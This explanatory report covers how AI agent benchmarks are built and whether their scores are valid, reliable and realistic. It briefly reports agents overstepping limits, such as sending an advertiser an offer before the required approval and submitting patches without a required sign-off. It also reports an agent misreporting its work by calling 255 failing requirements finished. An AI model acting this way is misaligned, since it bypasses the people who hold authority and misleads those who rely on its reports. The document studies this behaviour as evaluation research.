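# Benchmarking AI agents on realistic multi-step work, and whether the scores are valid

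## What an agent benchmark measures and what makes its score valid

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of computer tasks and a procedure for deciding whether an AI system completed each one. The tasks imitate work that people do on computers, such as fixing a bug in a program or posting a question to a forum. Researchers run the system on every task and publish the percentage it completes. Most earlier tests of language models consist of questions with short answers, which a script can check against an answer key. An agent benchmark also has to provide an environment for the system to work in, and the results are edited files or altered web pages. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that this complex setup and these unstructured results make such tests hard to get right.

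### The parts of a test

An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a terminal (a window for typed commands), a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far and writes its next action. Software carries out that action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or runs out of budget. The software around the model, called the *harness* or scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and step limit. The *environment* is the set of files, programs and websites in which the agent works.

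The *trajectory* is the record of everything the agent saw and did on one task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a chain:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening instruction, each G is something the model wrote, each R is the environment's reply, and ⊕ means "followed by". When the chain ends, a *grader* decides whether the run passes. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a check on the final state of a website, a comparison with a stored answer, another language model, or a person.

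Writers disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the agent, which chooses the next action, from the harness, which turns those choices into a running system. Bjarnason and colleagues count each pairing of a model with a harness as a separate agent. One argument for counting pairs is that a model can't be run on these tasks without some harness, so every published score belongs to a pair.

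### A repository task: SWE-bench

The best-known coding benchmark takes its tasks from routine work on open-source software. A *repository* is the folder that holds a program's source code and the history of every change to it. Many projects keep theirs on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an *issue*, a ticket describing the problem. A programmer with a solution writes a *patch*, a file listing the lines to remove and add, and submits it in a *pull request*, a proposal that the project's maintainers review and then merge or decline. Most projects also keep *unit tests*, short programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and check the output. For example, a test of an addition function might check that 2 and 3 give 5.

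In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned past software repairs into test questions. They collected some 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. For each candidate, they installed the project as it stood before the repair, ran the tests that came with the pull request, applied the repair and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed cases whose logs suggested that the tests called a function by a name introduced in the repair, since nobody could guess that name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

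The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the repair. It does not receive the *gold patch*, the human-written change that resolved the issue, and it never sees the tests that will decide its result. These come in two groups:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. They check that the problem is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed before and must still pass. They check that the change broke nothing else.

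The median task has a 140-word description and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files. The gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function, and the grader runs one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

One task comes from Astropy, a software library for astronomers that can read data tables in the QDP format. A user reported that Astropy crashed on a file containing the line "read serr 1 2". Astropy recognised such commands only in capitals, whereas the QDP program accepts either case. The human fix made the command matching ignore case, and made a similar change where the code looks for the marker of a missing value. Claude 2 found the right line but replaced the capitals in the pattern with lowercase letters, so Astropy would now accept "read serr" and reject "READ SERR". The patch failed the single fail-to-pass test and broke some of the eight tests that had passed before.

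A run counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that passes most of the tests scores zero, as does one that the grader cannot apply. In one experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, 1,078 of Claude 2's patches applied cleanly, and 110 of these passed every test. Another 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something else, so they count as failures, as do the hundreds that made no useful change.

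In that first study, the researchers gave each model the issue and a selection of files, and it wrote its patch in one go rather than working as an agent. Claude 2, the best performer, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Later teams tested agents on the same task format. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened.

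### A browser task: WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the corresponding test for work in a browser. Live websites change and block automated visitors, so the researchers hosted their own: a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, a content manager for running an online store, and a map. They filled most of these with data from the real counterparts. Each site runs in a Docker container, a sealed package of software that a tester can delete and restart to return the site to its exact starting state. The agent begins logged in as a particular user, such as a shop customer with more than 35 past orders.

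The team created the 812 tasks by writing 241 templates with blanks, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and filling each in about three ways. Tasks from the same template can differ considerably in difficulty. For example, copying one named code project takes a few clicks, while copying every project that belongs to Facebook means repeating those clicks many times.

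One task is "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'". At each step the agent sees the current page's address, the open tabs and the page's content, which the harness can supply as a screenshot, as raw code or as a simplified outline in which every button and text box has a number. The agent replies with one action, such as clicking element 1582, typing text, scrolling, opening a new tab or going back. It has 30 steps to find the forum about New York, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The grader checks only the newest post, not how the agent made it. The post's address must contain "/f/nyc" and its text must contain "a car in NYC".

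Other tasks require an answer instead of a change to the site ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), and the grader compares the agent's reply with a stored one. A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop lists no contact number, so an agent asked for one should reply "N/A". Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, and about half of their failures came from misreading the request or finishing only part of it. The best agent in 2023, built on GPT-4, had a success rate of 14.41%.

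### From single verdicts to a score

The main score for either benchmark is the *pass rate*, the number of tasks passed divided by the number in the set. In a set of 500, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, whether it takes an engineer five minutes or five hours. Many publications call this rate pass@1, meaning the chance that an agent solves a task on the first attempt.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pass rate is the output of a pipeline rather than a direct measurement of skill, and that a fault anywhere in the pipeline changes the score. Five parts of the pipeline are worth considering separately.

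**The task.** Its author may leave out of the description something that the grader insists on, or ask for something nobody can do.

**The environment.** OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, includes a task about the computer's battery percentage, but Dong and colleagues found that the simulated computer had no battery.

The same model can score differently on the same tasks depending on its prompt and harness. Zhou and colleagues at first told their agents to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. When they deleted that instruction, its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. Changing the harness can affect the score far more. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) measured 33% for DeepSeek's model R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another harness.

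**The grader.** One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts the task called for, but the grader failed it. Marking correct work as a failure is a *false negative*, and marking wrong or incomplete work as a success is a *false positive*.

A developer may publish a score as a single percentage without stating the harness, the number of attempts or the version of the tasks. Readers then compare scores that came from different tests.

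Dong and colleagues rechecked 150 trajectories that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was *broken*, meaning that its description, environment or grader was so faulty that the result showed nothing about the agent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 22%. The sample also contained no recorded successes, so the audit gives no estimate of false positives.

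### Three kinds of validity

A score is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Zhu and colleagues split the requirement for agent benchmarks into two conditions. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent did the task. Put together they form a chain of equivalences:

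has the ability ⇔ does the task ⇔ passes the grader

Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction. The pass rate falls when an impossible task stops a capable agent or a strict grader rejects correct work (a false negative). It rises when a shortcut lets an incapable agent through or a lax grader accepts incorrect work (a false positive). Because these errors offset each other, a benchmark can have many of both kinds and still have a believable average.

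*External validity* is whether results on a benchmark carry over to the real work it stands for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments on AI assistance, frames this as "To whom and where do findings generalize?" and allows an answer only for populations, tasks and settings that the researcher has named, so no benchmark is externally valid in general. For example, 850 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks come from Django. A high SWE-bench score is decent evidence that an agent can resolve bug reports in well-kept Python libraries, but weaker evidence that it can do the same in a bank's private code in another language.

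A hypothetical example shows how the three kinds of validity differ. Suppose a company wants to know whether agents can do its bookkeeping. In each test task, the agent gets twenty typed invoices and a ledger with one wrong amount, which it has to correct. The agent has everything it needs and can find the error only by comparing the ledger with the invoices, so the task is valid. The grader compares the whole ledger with a correct copy, so the outcome check is valid too. An agent scores 95%. But the company's real invoices arrive as photographs of crumpled paper, some never arrive, and its bookkeeper spends most of the day writing to suppliers about them. The score therefore lacks external validity, and changing the grader would not help. The company needs to use different tasks or draw a more modest conclusion.

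Small changes to the same test would damage its validity in other ways. If the wrong amount lacked the decimal places that every other entry had, an agent could spot it without checking the other nineteen, and the test would lose task validity. If the grader checked only that the ledger had changed, the test would lose outcome validity, even though the tasks were as good as before.

Measurement researchers have an older and broader term, *construct validity*, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it claims to measure. For an agent benchmark, this roughly means task validity and outcome validity. Neither can hold strictly, because ability comes in degrees and an agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on another.

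### Reliability

That last problem is one of *reliability*. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) follows measurement theory in distinguishing reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, from construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A grader that rejects the same correct patch every time is perfectly reliable but wrong. More runs will average out chance variation, but they won't correct that grader's error.

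Chance alone can change an agent's benchmark score by several percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each, and collected 60,000 trajectories. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs. Scores still varied with the model's temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words. A two-point gain that a developer reports from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

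The pass rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent can pass reliably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran Anthropic's model Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 all five times. A company that plans to leave an agent unattended would care mostly about those 12 tasks.

AI laboratories publish these scores when they launch models, and OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified has become a standard metric in such releases. OpenAI also says that tracking and forecasting these coding abilities is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs. If a score is too high, customers may buy a tool that does not work, and if it is too low, developers may miss an ability that requires precautions.

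## What makes a multi-application task realistic

A task is *realistic* to the extent that it resembles the work it stands for. The bookkeeping test with typed invoices fell short because it left out most of the bookkeeper's day. Two people can easily disagree about whether a task feels realistic, but they can check the answers to six narrower questions:

- Did the task come from somebody's actual work, from a forum question or from the test author's imagination?
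- How long does a competent person need?
- How many applications does it involve, and does the work in one depend on what happened in another?
- Does the request contain every fact the agent needs, or must the agent find some of them in old messages and files?
- Does the situation change while the agent is working?
- Does the agent have to consult other people?

A task may be realistic in one of these ways and artificial in the rest. The two versions of OSWorld, from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, differ in nearly all of these ways.

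### Realism, difficulty and length

*Difficulty* is how often an agent or a person fails at a task. Some very difficult tasks don't resemble anyone's job, and plenty of real office work is easy. In one task from XLANG's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the agent has to reserve a hotel suite in Paris while a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen and getting in the way. An agent that works from screenshots locates the Close button and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. A person would close the pop-up in a second or two. Booking sites do show pop-ups, but few of them move around, so this one adds a lot of difficulty and little realism.

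Length doesn't guarantee realism either, since repetition can lengthen any task. The first OSWorld includes a task of marking multiple-choice exam papers that takes 104 actions, most of which repeat the same comparison. For the second version, XLANG rejected tasks that were long only because they repeated a step or combined unrelated jobs, and kept those in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

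The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of a task's length because it depends on the harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps per task when the harness allowed one action at a time, and 103 when the model could send several together. Human working time doesn't depend on the harness, and *OSWORLD 2.0* estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. These estimates predict difficulty for agents only loosely. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, meaning that five models averaged less than 30% of the available credit. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% were still hard, and only 11% were easy, with an average above 70%.

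### The first OSWorld: short jobs on a real desktop

The first version of OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks, though most testers leave out eight that involve Google Drive. The agent receives an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Ubuntu Linux, with ordinary programs such as the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the browser Chrome. It controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short commands. When it stops, a script checks the state of the machine. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

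Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task and thought that the tasks resembled things people do on computers all the time, but that most were a small piece of some larger activity. The median task needs six actions, only about 12% need more than 20, and about a third involve more than one application. In one task, the agent must fill the background of an open image with green without changing the object in front. A designer might do this several times a day, but passing the task gives little idea of whether the agent could produce a whole brochure.

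Many of the tasks also need less pointing and clicking than the phrase "computer use" suggests. Epoch AI estimated that an agent could complete about 15% of them by typing commands in a terminal, and could replace much of the intended clicking in another 30% with terminal commands and short Python programs. In one task, the agent has to fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. An office worker would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a few lines of code also work, and the grader accepts both. The method doesn't matter to a customer who needs the cells filled, but it makes the score weaker evidence for a developer who wants to know whether a model can operate a program with the mouse.

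The instructions are often unclear. One begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and continues with slides 4 and 5. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group of boxes. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other correctly guessed that it meant aligning the text in the top box. In another task, a user complains that Chrome always opens a certain website and asks "What should I do?" This reads as a request for advice, but the agent has to change something on the computer to pass.

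Some ambiguity in task instructions could count as realistic, since real requests are unclear too, but an office assistant can ask what the boss meant. The first OSWorld gives the agent nobody to ask, and its grader usually accepts only one interpretation, so an agent with all the necessary computer skills can fail by making a sensible guess. Epoch AI could not say how many tasks have this problem, but it put the upper limit at 28% because people completed 72% of the original tasks.

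The choice of software seems to matter less. Most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office rather than Linux and LibreOffice, but Epoch AI suspected this was not a big problem, partly because training on one operating system seems to help a model on another.

### OSWorld 2.0: longer jobs with missing facts

XLANG designed each task in the June 2026 version as a whole job, from a user's request to a finished product.

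| | OSWorld (2024) | OSWorld 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
| Source of tasks | Test authors, forums, tutorials | Mostly trained annotators, with real or adapted documents where possible |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Average applications per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Tasks with unstated facts to work out | No count | 43 |
| Tasks that change during the work | None by design | 10 |
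| Tasks in which the agent should ask the user | None | 6 |

The figure of 2.44 includes applications that agents opened during trial runs, whether or not the task called for them. Based on the instructions and starting files alone, 64.8% of the tasks require two or more applications. Some of the others are still demanding. In one, the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. A recorded run took 202 steps and earned 35% of the credit.

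*OSWorld 2.0* describes its tasks as coming from real professional scenarios. This is only loosely true, because most of the jobs are educated reconstructions, although many of the documents are real. A small team of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned how people use the software from video tutorials and manuals, then drafted tasks based on Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own working lives. XLANG also interviewed practitioners, which produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks because respondents rarely supplied missing details afterwards. Tasks proposed by a language model had implausible documents and barely related operations. Complete workflows from real companies would be a better source, but companies seldom publish them because they contain private data.

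The agent works with copies of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank, a team chat and a visa application site, which XLANG built and hosts. Each task starts on a computer that somebody appears to have been using for a while, with desktop files, old messages and past submissions whose names, dates and amounts are consistent. In 39 tasks, the agent also has to deal with conflicting or outdated information.

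Sometimes the information goes out of date while the agent is working. In one task, an accountant wants a purchase order form that follows the manager's rules, which are in a chat channel. While the agent is reading the purchase requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only at the start will follow outdated rules when it fills in the form. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's layout intact but missed one of the late approvals.

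For tasks in which the agent should ask a question, a language model plays the user and answers from a short list of facts. In one such task, which involves student visa paperwork, the student needs to show $18,000 but has a bank certificate for $12,000, and the agent should stop and say so. By XLANG's count, only six of the 108 tasks need a question, so an agent that never asked one could in principle still complete 94% of the tasks. The overall score therefore shows very little about whether an agent knows when to ask.

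### An expense claim, step by step

One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* combines several of these features. The user has attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs back. The agent should follow the employer's reimbursement guide, find the receipts by email, check them against the bank account and copy personal details from an earlier claim. A recorded run took 493 steps across five applications:

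1. By step 9 the agent has scrolled through the guide and found the account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It can't fill in the form correctly without these.
2. At step 10 it turns to the inbox, which holds messages about the conference, the flights and two Airbnb stays. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The agent needs the total.
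3. At step 139 it opens the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions by "Travel". This brings up two flights and the two Airbnb payments, and it compares them with the receipts.
5. At step 274 it runs a Python program that assembles three documents with screenshots of the evidence.
6. At step 290 it starts the new claim and enters the details it collected from the guide and the earlier claim.
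7. At step 492, after entering five expenses, attaching the documents and choosing an approver, it submits the claim.

The agent earned 76% of the credit. Its claim gave the wrong location for a daily allowance, and the attachments were missing a few images. A finance office might well have sent it back for these errors.

This task is long because its parts depend on one another. If the agent misreads a code at step 9, the form it begins nearly 300 steps later will be wrong, however well it handles the form. Using a real receipt also matters, because an invented one would probably have shown a single amount. A new email can also arrive and change the claim while the agent is working, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting.

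### Full completion and partial credit

The grader for OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. An agent completes a task only if every checkpoint passes, but it also receives a partial score for the checkpoints that pass. Epoch AI uses full completion in its chart of the benchmark and includes the partial score in the accompanying data.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in *OSWORLD 2.0*, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and earned a partial score of 49.5%. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition of the original OSWorld benchmark. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the OSWorld 2.0 figures describe agents of mid-2026 rather than the best available at the end of that year.

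Which of the two scores is more useful depends on who will deal with the unfinished part. If a person checks every claim before it goes out, an agent that does three quarters of the work may save them an hour. If the agent submits the incomplete claim itself, the user gets a rejected claim. Full completion is also a harsh standard for a task with many checkpoints. An agent with an independent 97.5% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete the whole task only about half the time, because 0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.5. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause the agent to fail several, but a longer list still leaves more ways to fail.

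Length accounts for some of the drop between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. XLANG also read the trajectories and found that the agents could generally click and write code well enough. More often, they failed because they forgot a condition in the request, overlooked a new message, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted the work without checking it.

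### Work that depends on colleagues

The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 answers questions about the user's own request. In most jobs, the worker also depends on colleagues who know different things and have authority over different decisions. TheAgentCompany (2024), an early attempt to include such colleagues, placed agents in a simulated company with workplace software and coworkers played by language models. These coworkers mostly provided information. Several benchmarks from November and December 2026 give colleagues a larger role.

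*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested coding agents on 101 development assignments, each in a different open-source project. The agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues and has to find out what to build. A German news article, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), gives further details. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The requirements are spread among six colleagues on average, and the agent can also search a project board, documents and old chats. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, whereas a typical reference solution in SWE-bench changes about 15.

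The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments. In another experiment, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and a second model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. Trouble finding out the requirements therefore explains some of the failed tests, but the very low completion rate is probably due more to the size of the assignments than to poor teamwork. The numbers are too small to be sure, since eight successes in 101 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

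In its trajectories, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that colleagues asked it to wait for an answer 450 times, and that it never asked again in 153 of those cases. It reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned about 2% of what the colleagues knew.

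SWE-CoWork combines a hard coding job with a hard search for information, so its main score can't separate the two. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) keeps the technical work easy. The agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing, and its work arrives by email, chat and calendar. In one task, it is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. Updating the listings and telling the people affected is simple, but the agent may not offer the show's advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, obeyed this rule in one of three runs. In the other two, it sent the offer too early, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

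Astra 6.2 completed 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. Among tasks with three graded runs, it completed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. Each task has several checks. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. Their lowest pass rate was 61.3%, on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. The tasks are hard for agents, although most involve nothing more technical than a schedule or an email.

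Barres and colleagues also asked people whether the tasks were realistic. Reviewers judged the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews, and professionals who worked through some of the days gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5. Working alone, they fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. They were new to the company and their clock ran at eight times normal speed, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how an experienced employee would do.

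A realistic task can still be atypical. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks for CoworkerBench, and the researchers accepted 100, all of which had been failed by at least one of four models. An agent that scores 68% on these tasks would probably complete a larger share of ordinary work, which isn't selected for difficulty.

Both of these benchmarks test one agent among simulated colleagues. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026), every member of the team is an agent under test. *SWE-Team-Bench* turns 246 SWE-bench issues into 250 scenarios in which four or five agents act for different people, each with private notes and limited powers. Only the programmer's agent can edit the code. The code owner's agent has to approve the change and name the files it covers, and only the agent in charge of testing can submit the patch. The benchmark runs the usual SWE-bench tests on the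 result and separately checks whether the team followed the required process.

The best of three teams built on frontier models resolved 35.2% of the issues. Even when a team completed every required step, its patch failed the tests in 63% to 81% of runs, depending on the model. When an agent whose sign-off was required could not read its records, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually submitted the patch without the sign-off. A test with a single agent and full access would not have shown either problem.

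### Whether simulated colleagues behave like real ones

Working with a simulated colleague is a realistic demand on the agent, but the colleague's behavior also affects the score. The colleague might reveal a secret too readily, forget to object or invent a fact, and the agent would then pass or fail because of that mistake. Barres and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, including *Lost in Simulation*, which found that changing only the simulated people can alter an agent's score.

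One way to control this is to write the colleagues' lines in advance. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which uses prewritten lines according to Barres et al., gives the agent a nine-hour workday among 15 simulated colleagues. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 69.6% of the 56 workdays, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Prewritten lines are the same for every agent, which makes scores easier to compare. But they can't adapt to questions their writer did not foresee, which are common in conversation.

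In CoworkerBench, a language model writes most of what the simulated colleagues say. A colleague can speak only when a message or change from the agent reaches it, or when the task's script includes a turn for it. Colleagues speak first 422 times in all under these scripts, and about a third of those messages have fixed wording. After each run, software checks whether the scripted events happened as planned and discards the run if they did not.

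To test this arrangement, the researchers ran three agents on 30 tasks with each of two other models playing the colleagues. No agent's score changed significantly, although 30 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points. In a separate check, they found that in 23 of 798 runs (2.9%), a colleague had broken its instructions in a way that could affect the result. Excluding those runs changed no agent's score by more than 0.6 points.

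These are good results for reliability, but they don't show that the simulated colleagues behave like people. All three models could be unusually patient or helpful in the same way, and swapping one for another would not reveal this. Barres et al. acknowledge that their simulated colleagues may be more cooperative than real ones. A better test would use human colleagues in some runs and compare the agents' scores with those from the simulated runs.

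The same doubt applies to the 153 unanswered questions in SWE-CoWork. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and Cornelißen notes that the study did not examine whether real people would have answered differently. A human colleague who says "give me an hour" sometimes comes back with the answer without being reminded. If the simulated colleagues always wait for a reminder, an agent that trusts them to follow up will do worse on the benchmark than it would in a real office.

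Even a simulation that works as intended can contain details that reveal it is artificial. In the visa task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, one agent noticed the missing $6,000 and asked the simulated user for a new bank certificate, which the user supplied. The agent then pointed out that the new file was in a hidden folder with a random name and had the same account number and dates as the old one. It asked the user about this before continuing. The odd folder was probably a by-product of how the test delivers files, but to the agent it looked like a sign of forgery.

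### What realism costs

Each change that makes a task more realistic also makes it harder to reproduce or grade, some much more than others. A task that hides an employee number in an old expense claim is still easy to reproduce and grade, because the file is the same in every run and the grader can compare the agent's entry with the correct number.

A changing situation is harder to reproduce because what happens depends on how fast the agent works. If a message arrives after ten minutes, a slow agent will see it halfway through the job, while a fast one may already have finished. CoworkerBench avoids this with a simulated clock that advances 30 seconds each time the agent takes a turn, however long the model takes to think, so every agent faces the same deadlines. But reading a long contract takes no more time on this clock than reading one line, so the test loses some of the time pressure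 of real work.

Tasks with realistic outputs are harder to grade than tasks with realistic situations. A script can check a bank balance, but it can't easily assess whether an email suits a client. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, a language model makes such judgments, which account for 11.5% of the total score.

Long tasks also take more effort to build and more money to run, so a benchmark can include fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks. At that price, few testers will run the whole set ten times to measure how much the score varies by chance. Even if Opus 4.8 got the same result every time it tried a given task, its score of 20.6% on 108 tasks would be compatible with a success rate of about 14% to 29% on similar tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 18.2%, a difference of two or three tasks.

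Some designers give up one kind of realism to gain another. Wang and colleagues give their agents a more realistic team than SWE-bench does, but a much less realistic program to repair. To keep team runs affordable and to separate teamwork from the search for the right file, they cut each codebase down to the parts around the human fix and its tests. The reduced codebases have a median of four files and 116 lines, compared with nearly 1,900 files in SWE-bench.

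## How human-verified task sets are built

Programmers wrote the bug reports and test files behind SWE-bench for one another, often during a longer discussion, and not as exam questions. The tests check for the fix that the project chose, so they can reject other fixes that would have worked. Tasks that researchers write for a benchmark can also be unclear or impossible. Benchmark makers therefore have people check tasks before using them to score agents.

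*Verification* means that people review each task to decide whether it is fit for testing agents. A *verified set* is what they have after filtering or repairing the tasks, and it may still contain errors. The word covers three kinds of work:

- *Filtering.* Reviewers judge each task and discard those that look faulty. The surviving tasks stay as they were.
- *Repair.* People rewrite an unclear description, correct a grader or rebuild an environment. WebArena Verified, for example, is a repaired edition of the browser benchmark.
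- *Solving.* People do the task themselves with the information an agent would have, which shows that it is possible.

SWE-bench Verified relies mainly on filtering. SWE-Bench Pro adds a lot of repair, and OSWorld 2.0 also had people solve every task.

### Filtering: SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models could do software work on their own, but some of the tasks looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The project's programmers decided to retire the setting, so an agent that made it work instead would fail the test. To pass, the function must issue a warning with the exact wording the programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

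To find such tasks, OpenAI brought in 93 software developers with Python experience. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entry test for the developers. The developers then reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench, with three people separately reviewing each one. They had time to get to know the code and did not have to be experts in the projects.

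OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told each reviewer to imagine being an experienced engineer who has the codebase and the issue but nobody to ask. Reviewers had to ignore external links and the discussion below the issue, since the agent would get neither. They rated the description first. After studying the gold patch and the tests, they rated whether all reasonable solutions would pass. They explained each rating in at least 100 characters.

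| Rating | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | All possible solutions would pass |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions would pass, but some unusual ones might fail |
| 2 | It is unclear what a solution would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions would fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or broad, or check something else |

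Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers rated it 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total, so at least 31% must have been flagged for both. About 540 tasks remained. To reach a final set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour, which came to 45, and chose the rest at random.

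Taking the worst rating removes more faulty tasks but also loses sound ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound task in ten. Three independent reviewers would then discard 27% of the sound tasks, because 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. If each reviewer also notices 70% of faults, only about 3% of faulty tasks would get past all three. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict, so the 68.3% is not an estimate of how many SWE-bench tasks are broken.

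The actual reviewers often disagreed. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, analysed the published ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before they trust a set of labels. Agreement was 0.41 for the ratings of the tests. For the ratings of the descriptions, *SPICE* gives 0.24 in one part and 0.21 in another. With agreement this low, OpenAI would probably have selected a noticeably different set of 500 tasks if three other reviewers had rated each one.

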